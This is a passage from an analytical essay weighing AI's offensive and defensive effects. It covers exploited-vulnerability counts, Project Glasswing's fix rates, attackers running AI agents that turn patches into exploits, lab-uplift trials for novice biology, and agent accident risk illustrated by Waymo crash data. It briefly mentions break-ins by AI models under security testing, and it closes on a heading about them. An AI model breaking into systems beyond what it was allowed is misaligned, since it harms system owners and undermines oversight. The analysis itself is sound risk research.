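The two lead researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes the software that ran the agents, and the paper urges defenders to adopt such tools. Models have also improved greatly since then. Without expert help, Mythos Preview can do roughly the task that the best agent in BountyBench usually failed.

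### How many flaws do attackers use?

Most published flaws are never used in a known attack, so security companies keep lists of those that are. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), a report from the security data company VulnCheck, counted 495 flaws for which evidence of real attacks first appeared in the first half of 2026. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) gives 884 for all of 2025.

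Google's list is much shorter. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reports that Google recorded 141 exploited flaws between January and August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The number it rates high-risk rose from 28 to 75. Because these periods differ in length, monthly rates make the change clearer:

| Measure | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
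| Exploited flaws per month, VulnCheck (January–June 2026) | 73.7 | 82.5 | Up 12% |
| Exploited flaws per month, Google (January–August 2026) | 10.6 | 17.6 | Up 67% |
| High-risk exploited flaws per month, Google (January–August 2026) | 2.3 | 9.4 | Four times as many |
| Exploited zero-days per month, Google (January–August 2026) | 8 | 11 | Up 38% |

The number of flaws published each month more than doubled, from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. If we treat published flaws as a measure of defensive work and exploited flaws as a measure of harm, defensive work appears to be growing faster than harm using either company's total. But harm appears to be growing faster if we use Google's high-risk count instead of its total.

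The high-risk count is probably the closest of these to actual harm. Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*, quotes a Google analyst who defines a high-risk flaw as one that attackers can use reliably, usually on a wide scale, with a direct effect on security and no major obstacle. The increase is too large to be chance. At the 2025 rate, eight months would have produced about 19 high-risk exploited flaws, but there were 75.

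High-risk flaws account for all of the increase in Google's list. Without them, the list contains 99 flaws for 2025 and 66 for the first eight months of 2026, which is 8.25 a month in both years. Attackers seem to be using more high-risk flaws but no more of the others. The main weakness of this evidence is that it depends on Google's own ratings.

VulnCheck's list is longer partly because it gathers reports from many organisations and adds old flaws when evidence of an attack first appears. A third of its entries for early 2026 are flaws in software for managing websites, mostly WordPress add-ons. These entries could easily obscure a large rise in serious attacks.

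Garrity also reports that the number of exploited flaws equaled 1.4% of the number published in the first half of 2026, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. This share can fall without any drop in attacks, because it also depends on how many flaws people publish. If people publish 1,000 flaws and attackers use 20, the share is 2%. If AI then helps researchers publish another 1,000 that no attacker uses, the share falls to 1%.

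### Are attacks coming sooner?

For flaws on VulnCheck's list, the median time between publication and the first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. A company that takes 100 days to install a patch would have been protected before attackers used the typical flaw in 2025, but not in 2026.

VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), the full version of Garrity's report, has the counts behind the median. Converted to monthly rates, they show where the change came from:

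| Time from publication to first evidence of exploitation | Flaws per month, 2025 | Flaws per month, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Already exploited by the day of publication | 21.3 | 19.3 |
| 1–31 days | 6.7 | 12.5 |
| 32–365 days | 19.0 | 26.0 |
| 1–2 years | 7.7 | 9.3 |
| More than 2 years | 19.0 | 15.3 |

Attacks on unpublished flaws didn't increase. The number of flaws that attackers first used after the first day but within a month of publication nearly doubled. The median time from publication to first use fell partly because attackers started using fewer flaws that were more than two years old, which would lower the median even if attacks hadn't become faster.

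Garrity himself describes early exploitation as steady. He grouped flaws by publication date and found that attackers had exploited about 200 of those published in early 2026 within 31 days, compared with 194 and 196 for similar periods in the two previous years. His count combines the first two rows of the table, so the fall in the first offsets much of the rise in the second.

Google's researchers think attackers may find it easier to use AI to study patches and announcements than to discover new flaws, which would explain a rise in attacks shortly after publication. But Google also saw zero-days increase, with 22 in August alone, after the period VulnCheck covered. One month is too short to establish a trend. The two companies also define zero-days slightly differently: VulnCheck's cut-off is the day someone publishes the flaw, while Google counts flaws that attackers used before a patch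 was publicly available.

### Are the flaws that AI finds more dangerous?

Garrity compiled a list of 1,061 flaws that people found with the help of AI. Attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, which is close to the general rate of 1.4%. He concludes that flaws found with AI are not inherently more likely to attract attacks.

But fourteen is so few that the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 0.8% to 2.2%, so AI-found flaws could be much safer or more dangerous than average. Some were also published only recently, and attackers may still exploit them.

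A bigger limitation is that these are flaws that someone found and reported, so they show what happens when defenders use AI to look for flaws. Attackers who find a flaw with AI keep it to themselves, and it gets onto the list only if someone later discovers it and works out how they found it. In May 2026 Google reported that it had found an attacker who had an exploit made with the help of AI and planned to use it widely. Google thinks its discovery may have prevented the attack. Its chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, told Axios that there are "probably many more" zero-days like it that nobody has traced to AI (*AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns*, 2026).

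Google also found that the flaws AI discovers tend to be more serious. Half of the flaws it believes AI discovered would let an attacker run programs on the victim's machine remotely, compared with 26% of the others. Google largely attributes this to what people use the agents to examine, since research programmes use them to check important infrastructure.

Attackers can also exploit the flaws that defenders find. In early 2026, an AI research agent found a serious flaw in remote-access software from the company BeyondTrust. One group of attackers was using the flaw within four days of its publication, and five more were using it within a week. They stole data and installed further malicious software. The agent had done what its makers wanted, but the benefit depended on customers installing the patch within days.

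### How much has Project Glasswing fixed?

The largest public record of AI-assisted defence comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026 to give selected security researchers access to its best models. By November 2 the project had produced 37,966 findings, including possible flaws that nobody had checked. The public ledger listed some of these findings individually and marked only 217 as fixed.

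Garrity, the project's most persistent critic, calls the result "a staggering failure" in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Between early September and early November, Anthropic added 11,813 findings and recorded 15 more fixes.

The share of flaws fixed depends on what counts as a finding. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that 1,654 of the ledger's 7,349 entries are duplicates and that Anthropic has withdrawn another 419, which leaves 5,276 distinct flaws. Anthropic had not yet told the software's maintainers about 193 of them.

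| Fixes compared with | Number | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|
| All findings | 37,966 | 0.6% |
| Entries in the public ledger | 7,349 | 3.0% |
| Distinct flaws in the ledger | 5,276 | 4.1% |
| Distinct flaws the maintainers know about | 5,083 | 4.3% |

The last row is the fairest test of how well maintainers are keeping up, because it covers only flaws they know about. Even among these, more than 95% have no recorded fix.

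However, the ledger misses some repairs. Garrity traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic, more than twice the number of fixes in the ledger. Mozilla made 423 Firefox fixes in one month, and although not all of them came from Mythos Preview, they show how much a well-staffed organisation can repair. The ledger may better reflect what small open-source projects can repair.

Anthropic blames a shortage of people. In October it said it had found more than 29,000 possible flaws and checked only about 6,000 by hand. It then introduced a scanner that lets maintainers request reports and check them themselves. It had also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for every report. Garrity objects that this moves the work of checking onto the volunteers the project promised to help. cURL's maintainers had assessed 25 of the 34 reports he cites, rejecting 19 and rating the other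 six as low severity.

Anthropic says 94.2% of its findings are real, which is hard to reconcile with cURL's experience. But cURL is only one project, and experts have already searched its code unusually thoroughly, so it is a poor guide to the average project.

The duplicates may be good news for defenders. Garrity attributes them to delay, since the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find and fix the same flaw. If he is right, independent searches now overlap substantially, which Garfinkel and Dafoe suggested automation might cause. But overlap also means attackers may find the flaws still in the queue.

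There is little sign of that so far. Attackers have used only two of the 442 published flaws, or 0.45%, which is below the general rate. Garrity takes this as evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but we would equally expect a low rate if defenders had repaired the flaws in time.

### The PHP flaws

On October 21, 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language that many websites use, released patches for two flaws. Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most of them didn't work, and AI had probably written them, according to *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026).

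Even an exploit that doesn't work takes up defenders' time, because someone has to check it. AI can produce such exploits much faster than experts can reject them, as with the false bug reports that cURL received.

A list of exploited vulnerabilities would include at most two flaws from this episode, and it would not show the time spent on checking. The benefit is that every patched server is now free of two flaws that attackers might have found first.

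### Attacks that agents carried out

In November 2026, Google reported what it believes is the first case of attackers fully automating both finding and exploiting software flaws. It had found an exposed server on which a group of AI agents turned newly released patches into attacks and launched them. Comments in the server's files were in Russian, and the stolen data it held suggested that the attackers were interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Google didn't name a group or a state.

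Otto describes this as an attack that AI ran from beginning to end, but Google's own statement covers only finding and exploiting flaws. Someone still had to build the system, connect it to AI models and decide what to do with the stolen data. But the attackers had automated work that used to require considerable skill.

Other attackers have adopted agents that security professionals built to test their own defences. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, reports that the FBI issued an alert about one of these tools on November 13. Attackers had used it since at least August against organisations in finance, government, technology, defence, healthcare and energy. Google also saw such tools used against a US aerospace organisation and targets across Asia. The users included criminals and suspected Chinese spies.

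These cases are strong evidence that testers and attackers rely on the same skills, since both can use the same program. They are weaker evidence about the amount of harm, because the published accounts list sectors and regions but not the number of victims or their losses. They are also separate from break-ins by models under test, where no attacker intended harm.

According to Google, the tools currently act quickly but leave traces that make them easier to catch. Google expects later versions to be stealthier. If so, the number of known attacks by agents could fall while the total rises.

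### Who does the counting?

Nearly everyone who publishes these figures has a commercial interest in them. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) presents the November findings together with a Google product that defends against such attacks. Anthropic sells the models that find the flaws. VulnCheck sells information about which flaws attackers are using, so it benefits if customers believe that only a few flaws need urgent fixes.

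Google gains when attackers appear formidable, while VulnCheck gains when most new flaws appear unimportant. Their agreement that exploitation has risen is therefore more persuasive than either company's account of how much. A third seller, Rapid7 (2026), reports that the number of new, severe flaws that attackers used doubled in 2025, from 71 to 146. That is closer to Google's account, and it shows that part of the rise came before Mythos Preview.

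### What the counts leave out

None of these lists measures damage. Suppose attackers use 20 flaws against 50 organisations each in one month, and ten flaws against 1,000 organisations each in the next. The number of exploited flaws halves, but the number of victims rises from 1,000 to 10,000. Agents make such a change more likely because they can quickly apply one exploit to many targets. The number of victims is also a poor measure of harm, since an attack on a hospital can do far more damage than one on a hobby website.

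The lists also leave out attacks that don't need a software flaw, such as those that use stolen passwords. An AI system that wrote more convincing fraudulent emails could therefore do great harm without affecting any count of exploited flaws. CIR Magazine's *AI drives rise in vulnerability disclosures* (2026) reports Beazley Security's figures for the second quarter of 2026, when published flaws rose by 36% in three months but additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose by only 10%. The methods attackers used to get into organisations changed little.

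Counts of known attacks also exclude undetected intrusions, and AI can change how many go undetected. If defenders use agents to read logs they once ignored, they will discover more attacks, and the count will rise even if attackers do nothing new. If attackers use agents to hide better, the count will fall. Nobody can work out from the count alone which effect is larger.

Estimating what would have happened without AI is the hardest part. The number of flaws submitted to the main US database rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to Greig, or about 29% a year. Submissions in the first three months of 2026 were a third higher than a year earlier, only slightly above that pace. At 29% a year, monthly publications would have risen from 5,045 in January to about 5,900 in August, instead of 10,740. On this trend, AI could plausibly account for at most the extra 4,800 or so, and APNIC's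 *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) attributes the surge partly to changes in how people report flaws.

There is no comparable trend for attacks. Google's high-risk count quadrupled, faster than the doubling Rapid7 saw the year before, but the two companies count different things. Attackers may also have had other reasons to become more active.

The benefits need the same comparison. Attackers exploit 1.4% of flaws in general. At that rate, they would have exploited about three of the 217 flaws repaired through Glasswing. The number could be much higher, since Anthropic says many of its findings are severe. It could also be close to zero if attackers would never have found the same flaws.

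## Does the answer change in biology?

In software, defenders can copy a patch to millions of machines at almost no cost. In biology, copying favors the attacker, because a contagious pathogen multiplies and spreads on its own, while a vaccine must be developed, tested, manufactured and delivered before it protects anyone. If AI doubled the speed of design work for both sides, it might therefore reduce attackers' total delay much more than defenders'.

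### A race against doubling

Designing a vaccine took little of the time needed to defend people against Covid-19. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and Moderna settled the design of its vaccine within days. The first volunteer received it in March, but British regulators did not authorise a vaccine that had passed a large trial until December. An AI system that designed vaccines instantly would have saved a few days out of about eleven months, while faster trials or manufacturing would have saved much more.

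Any time defenders save is valuable because infections multiply. Suppose 100 people have a new disease and the number doubles every week. After ten weeks, it reaches 102,400. Detecting the outbreak early enough to respond one week sooner halves the number infected when the response begins, and responding three weeks sooner cuts it to an eighth. Better detection could therefore do more good than better vaccine design.

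Some defenses, such as filtered indoor air and stockpiles of good masks, work even against diseases nobody has seen yet. They are probably the closest biology comes to the full coverage that defenders need in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, but somebody has to pay for them in advance.

### Skill, materials and time

Laboratory work slows good and bad users alike. Cells take time to grow, deliveries take days, and a contaminated experiment has to start over. Better advice can prevent some failures, but it can't make cells grow faster.

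Much of the work also depends on tacit knowledge, know-how that is hard to write down or teach. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study with employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, states that the main barrier for an untrained person is often skill rather than knowledge.

*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026) argues that people overrate this barrier because they lump easy skills together with hard ones. Jia, Bostock and Mak, who wrote the paper and work for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, estimate that a novice can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision, or weeks without. Diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented takes years of experience. If they are right, a lack of basic skill delays novices more than it stops them, and much depends on whether AI can supply the judgement needed to diagnose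 such failures.

### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of this question, which took place in a Massachusetts laboratory in the summer of 2025. The nonprofit Active Site recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. The 76 people in one group could use the internet but no AI, while the 77 in the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

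Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks. Three core tasks together simulated building a virus from its genetic sequence, but the trial used a harmless virus that can't reproduce by itself. Participants received safety training but no instructions for the tasks, and had to pick the right materials from a long list. The scientists who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

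Only four people with AI completed all three core tasks, compared with five people without it. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the rates for each task:

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring tiny volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
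| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

People with AI did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences is statistically significant. The difference in growing cells came closest to significance, and AI users also managed that task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 intermediate steps across the tasks, and for 21 of them, a larger share of people with AI than without it reached the step.

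So few people finished that the trial can rule out a very large effect but not a moderate one. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Applied to the internet group's 6.6%, that interval means AI could have moved the rate to anywhere from about 1.6% to about 17%. That range includes a doubling but falls well short of a fivefold improvement, which would be 33%. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, their trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

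Pooling all five tasks gave a more precise estimate. In that analysis, AI multiplied success at a typical task by 1.42, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI most likely helped modestly, though the data don't rule out a slight hindrance.

The trial may understate how much the same models could help a determined person. Two in five of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to ask what had gone wrong, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model. However, Active Site supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, and participants never had to combine the separate tasks into one project. So the low completion rates don't show that one novice in fifteen could complete the whole project alone.

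### Why a study on computers found much more

A second study from the same month had a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems that they could solve entirely on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices were right about 5% of the time with only the internet and more than 17% of the time with AI. The study's headline figure of 4.16 times is a ratio of odds, so the share of correct answers rose somewhat less. On three of the four tests that experts had also taken, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet.

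A model can give someone the answer to a computer problem, but in a laboratory the person still has to carry it out. This difference is not a sufficient explanation by itself. Suppose only 10% of novices can do the manual part of a task, and AI raises the share who know what to do from 20% to 60%. Overall success would still triple, from 2% to 6%. In a group of 76 people, though, that would be a rise from one or two successes to four or five, which a trial could easily miss.

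Uplift shrinks much more when people can find the answer without AI. If 80% of internet users work out what to do and AI raises this to 95%, overall success rises only from 8% to 9.5%. Zhang and colleagues found evidence for this on the one test where AI brought no improvement. All the participants had received the key scientific paper, and they scored 0.58 without AI and 0.53 with it. Active Site's participants had eight weeks to find such papers, so AI probably had less to add.

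The models also gave bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' chats and laboratory notebooks for the DNA task. Many of the 56 people in the AI group originally counted as requesting the right pieces of DNA had also requested extra pieces, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. The 12 who finished the task were therefore 41% of those who could have, which makes manual skill look like less of an obstacle than it did when they were compared with all 56.

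Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. If all 60 people who requested materials had started with a correct plan and succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have finished, or 32% of the AI group, compared with 18% of the internet group. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who recognised a good plan may also have been more careful in the lab. But it shows that part of the barrier in 2025 was a weakness of the models that is now disappearing.

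### Newer models and laboratory robots

Evidence from trials with human participants is slow to collect. Four leading models came out while the Active Site trial was running, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models and employs one of the trial's senior authors. METR recommends a new trial about every six months. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, but METR considers skilled staff harder to find than money.

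The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has reported stronger effects. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus when they had AI as when they had only the internet. AISI also found that novices with AI could succeed at hard laboratory tasks. These findings are compatible with Active Site's results, because writing a plan is closer to the computer study and the laboratory finding doesn't show how many novices would have succeeded without AI.

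The newest models still make many mistakes when they work alone. In *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a test of planning routine work with DNA, the best model, GPT-6 Astra, produced a complete and correct protocol only 27% of the time. Its failed protocols usually read like well-reasoned plans, with errors that only someone who already understood the experiment would notice. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) reports that models are better at drawing conclusions from experimental results than at tasks that need tacit knowledge or an expert's sense of the best approach.

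Agents that direct laboratory equipment could reduce the need for manual skill. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a model calculated how much liquid a robot should mix, while a person photographed the robot's workspace for the model. By November 2026, agents were doing more of the work. *LabApprentice* (2026) describes runs in which Claude Opus 5.5 wrote and ran the programs for robots and instruments, though people designed the experiments, worked at the bench and judged the results. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes a test, run in simulation, of how much of a laboratory project GPT-6.2 Astra can carry out alone.

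Automation of this kind should help legitimate users more at first, because they own the robots and an attacker can't copy laboratory equipment as easily as an agent. This advantage would shrink if laboratories that run experiments for remote customers did not check the customers' identities or orders.

### Do experts matter more than novices?

Many people who worry about biological attacks think novices are the wrong group to test. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with graduate training in science, and the FBI concluded that a US government biodefence researcher sent the anthrax letters of 2001. People with training also know what to ask and can tell when an answer is wrong. On this view, they will benefit from a new model well before novices do, so testing novices would reveal the danger too late.

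BenchBench-Cloning supports the point that a model is much more useful to someone who can judge its answers. GPT-6 Astra made ten attempts at each of 50 protocols and got at least one right for 36 of them. Someone who could always recognise the correct plan would therefore have a usable one 72% of the time, while someone who picked at random would do no better than the model's 27% success rate on a single attempt.

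GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* makes a related argument about specialised software for designing biological molecules. Agents can run some of this software for people who could not have used it before, and they let experts test far more designs than they could by hand. Agents therefore increase both the number of capable people and what the most capable can do.

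But people with some relevant expertise may gain more from AI than specialists do. Suppose AI raises the chance of completing a difficult project from 1% to 3% for a novice, from 10% to 40% for a scientist from a neighbouring field, and from 80% to 90% for a specialist. The scientist from the neighbouring field gains the most. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, also suggests that AI may help experts in adjacent fields fill gaps in their knowledge. Novices could still matter because there are many more of them.

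The balance of benefits and harms also depends on whether a model mainly helps experts or novices. Trained people develop nearly all drugs and vaccines, so a model that mainly helps experts speeds up that work but also makes a rare malicious expert more dangerous. A model that lets novices do advanced laboratory work adds less to medicine, because drug companies can already hire biologists. Helping novices may therefore do more harm relative to its benefits than helping experts, even if it is the less urgent danger.

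No trial on the scale of Active Site's has tested experts in a laboratory. METR explains that expert teams are harder to recruit and that success is harder to define for new research than for established procedures.

### What would uplift do to the chance of an outbreak?

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about how the Active Site trial relates to the risk that motivated it (Parry, Williams and colleagues, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). Before they knew the results, their median forecast was that 12% of novices would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. At 27%, about 21 people in the AI group would have finished, but only four did. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate.

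The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause a very large outbreak in 2028, meaning one with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% among those who answered again after learning the trial's results. They then considered imaginary results from a future trial:

| Imagined success rate with AI | Median chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 |
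|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

If the internet group's success rate stayed at 5%, a rate of 25% with AI would be a fivefold uplift. The forecasters thought this would make a large outbreak slightly more than twice as likely, so they expected harm to grow less than proportionally with novices' ability. The increase would be about this size if roughly a third of the original risk rose in proportion to novices' success and the rest stayed the same. The rest could come from states, experts or accidents, since "human-caused" includes laboratory leaks.

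These estimates are opinions about an event with few precedents, and they vary widely. In the first survey, a quarter of the forecasters put the chance at 0.005% or less, and another quarter at 1% or more. The forecasters may have treated a fivefold uplift as a sign that AI had improved in other ways, so the higher risk may not all come from novices. But an outbreak counts only if it kills many people or does great damage, so the estimates should already allow for any improvement the forecasters expected in vaccines and detection.

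The forecasters didn't expect a fivefold uplift soon. Their median forecast for the AI group was 7% if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026 and 11% in 2030. The finding that newer models avoid their predecessors' mistakes is a reason to expect higher figures.

### Drugs, and the slow part of medicine

Most of the benefit of AI in biology is unrelated to outbreaks. Rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, is one of the most advanced products so far. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI to find it. In *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (September 2026), the company announced the start of a Phase 3 trial, the large test that normally comes before a request for approval. It calls this the first such trial of a drug from generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well.

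Better drug design cannot remove the years of testing, because patients have to take a drug for long enough to show whether it helps. Suppose it normally takes four years to find a drug and eight to test it. If AI cuts the first stage to one year, that stage becomes four times as fast, but the total time falls by only a quarter, from 12 years to nine.

AI could do more good by choosing better drug candidates. If one drug in ten passes its trials today, and AI raises this to two in ten, the same number of trials produces twice as many drugs. Rentosertib's results can't establish whether this is happening, since a single drug could succeed or fail for many reasons.

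Research tools may also save laboratory time. Moran writes in *AI co-scientist performs biomedical research ‘at expert level’ in less time* that scientists at Stanford University developed their research assistant Biomni because discovery is getting slower and more expensive, even as the data and tools available to biologists keep growing. OpenAI is testing whether its models can predict which hypotheses an experiment will support. A model that did this well would save laboratory time by letting researchers skip experiments that were likely to fail, though each experiment they did run would take just as long.

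Developers can try to give such tools to the people most likely to use them well. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5* (2026) describes a model for life-science research that only eligible organisations can use. This restriction hinders medicine relatively little, because most drug development takes place in organisations that can apply, but it does exclude some amateurs and small groups.

### Which obstacles does AI remove?

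The main obstacles affect the two sides differently:

| Obstacle | For someone who wants to cause an outbreak | For someone developing a drug or vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | AI removes much of it for people without training | Experts have most of it already but can work faster |
| Manual skill | AI helped modestly in 2025, and newer models probably help more | Employers can hire trained staff |
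| Materials and equipment | AI gives advice but can't supply them | Money usually can |
| Testing | No regulator requires it | Trials take years, with or without AI |
| Distribution | A contagious pathogen spreads by itself | Factories, clinics and willing patients are all necessary |

Greater capability has the largest effect on the first row, where a malicious novice has more to gain than a drug company. So far it has had little effect on testing and distribution, which slow only the beneficial user. This suggests that the same gain in capability could raise the chance of misuse by a larger factor than it raises the output of medicine.

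But multiplying a very small chance of misuse may do less expected harm than a modest improvement in medicine does good. The median forecaster thought that fivefold uplift would add 0.4 percentage points to the annual chance of a large outbreak. If such an outbreak killed 100,000 people, the minimum under the survey's death-based definition, that would mean 400 more expected deaths a year, and one good drug might save more people than that. If it killed 10 million, it would mean 40,000 more expected deaths a year.

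Society has the most room to change the result in the third row. Companies that sell DNA or laboratory services can check orders and customers, which hinders attackers much more than it hinders legitimate hospitals and universities. Knowledge is harder to withhold once anyone can download a capable model.

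## Do more capable agents cause fewer accidents or worse ones?

Unlike misuse, accidents and misalignment can happen when nobody wants to do harm, even at a careful company with honest staff, so checking who has access to an agent does little to prevent them. A more capable agent makes fewer mistakes on any given task, which lowers the risk of accidents. But people then give it longer tasks and wider permissions, and watch it less closely, which raises the risk.

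### How a tenfold improvement can disappear

The expected harm from mistakes is the number of tasks times the mistakes per task times the average harm per mistake. Suppose a company's agent pays 1,000 invoices a month and gets one in 100 wrong. The agent saves $20 of staff time per invoice, and each mistake costs $100. The company then buys a better agent that gets one invoice in 1,000 wrong.

| Situation | Invoices | Mistakes | Cost of each mistake | Total harm | Total benefit |
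|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old agent | 1,000 | 10 | $100 | $1,000 | $20,000 |
| Better agent, same work | 1,000 | 1 | $100 | $100 | $20,000 |
| Better agent, ten times the work | 10,000 | 10 | $100 | $1,000 | $200,000 |
| Ten times the work, costlier mistakes | 10,000 | 10 | $500 | $5,000 | $200,000 |
| Ten times the work, very costly mistakes | 10,000 | 10 | $5,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 |

If the better agent processes ten times as many invoices, it makes ten mistakes, the same number as the worse agent, so total harm is no lower. If each mistake also costs five times as much, total harm is five times as high.

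But benefits have grown tenfold in the meantime, so harm has still grown more slowly than benefit. The number of tasks multiplies both, so it doesn't change the ratio between them. When mistakes per task fall to a tenth, harm outgrows benefit only if the cost of a mistake, relative to the value of a task, rises more than tenfold. That happens in the last row, and it could happen in practice if the company removed the agent's spending limit and gave it control of the whole bank account. Each invoice would still save $20, but one mistake could empty the account.

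Less supervision can also cancel an improvement. Suppose the old agent makes ten mistakes in 1,000 payments, and an employee who checks them catches nine. The better agent makes only one mistake in 1,000 payments, so the company stops checking. This saves the employee's time, but one mistake still gets through.

Even a company that keeps the employee may lose some of the protection, because it is hard to stay alert for a mistake that comes once in 1,000 payments. Drivers of partly automated cars have a similar problem. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the US road-safety research institute IIHS, notes that supervising such a car is monotonous enough to wear down drivers' attention, and that many trust the technology too much.

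Agents' tasks are getting longer. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. If tasks become three times as long, an agent has to make a third as many mistakes per minute of work to keep the same number of mistakes per task. The rise in payment tools that Stein recorded suggests that agents' permissions are growing too.

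A company that pays for its agent's mistakes has a reason to stop expanding the agent's role when the losses exceed the gains, but much less reason if the losses fall on people outside the company.

### Waymo's record

The best evidence that agents can reduce accidents comes from driverless taxis. A driverless car is an agent in a narrow sense, since it pursues a destination through thousands of decisions with little human supervision. Waymo, the company with the most data, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas:

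| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Over the whole distance, these rates amount to about 182 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,023. About three of Waymo's crashes caused serious injury or death, compared with an expected 58. Waymo's crashes were therefore both less frequent and less severe, although three is a small number for judging severity.

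Waymo takes data on its own crashes from reports that US law requires it to file, and data on human drivers' crashes from police records. It counts injuries to anyone, inside or outside its car, regardless of who was at fault. The human figures cover passenger vehicles on the same kinds of road, and Waymo weights them toward the districts where its cars drive most, because busy districts have more crashes.

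About 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for them. This adjustment favours Waymo, but without it the human rate would be about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo would still have 74% fewer.

Another objection is that the average human driver is a low standard, because the average includes drunk drivers and old cars. In a 25-million-mile insurance study that Waymo cites, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, so the age of the cars explains very little of the difference. A comparison with sober drivers is much harder because nobody has good figures on how many miles drunk people drive.

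IIHS independently reached similar conclusions using about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers removed duplicate reports and judged which crashes an ordinary person would have reported to the police. By that standard, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. It had 76% fewer reportable crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

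This record compares an agent with people and pools all of Waymo's software versions, so it doesn't directly show that a better agent has fewer accidents than a worse one. But Waymo's advantage over human drivers held as its fleet grew. Its injury-crash rate was also 82% below the human rate at 170 million miles, and again at 220 million miles, when Waymo (2026) added Atlanta to the analysis.

At the rates in the table, Waymo's cars could drive about 5.6 miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before injury crashes increased. Waymo's own estimate, that total driving would have to increase by more than 80% to cancel the safety gain, therefore understates its case. The calculation changes if passengers would otherwise have taken a train or stayed at home, because those miles replace no human driving and can only add crashes.

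### What the crash rate leaves out

The 82% figure applies only to surface streets. Waymo has driven too few freeway miles for a comparison, and too few miles overall to tell whether it reduces deaths specifically. Mistakes on freeways can do more harm because the cars are moving faster.

The move onto freeways shows how success in one setting can lead a company to try a harder one, where its earlier record is a poor predictor of performance.

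A crash rate also leaves out dangerous behaviour that does not cause a crash. If a car stops unexpectedly in the road, for example, Waymo's figures include the mistake only if another vehicle hits the car.

### Break-ins during security tests

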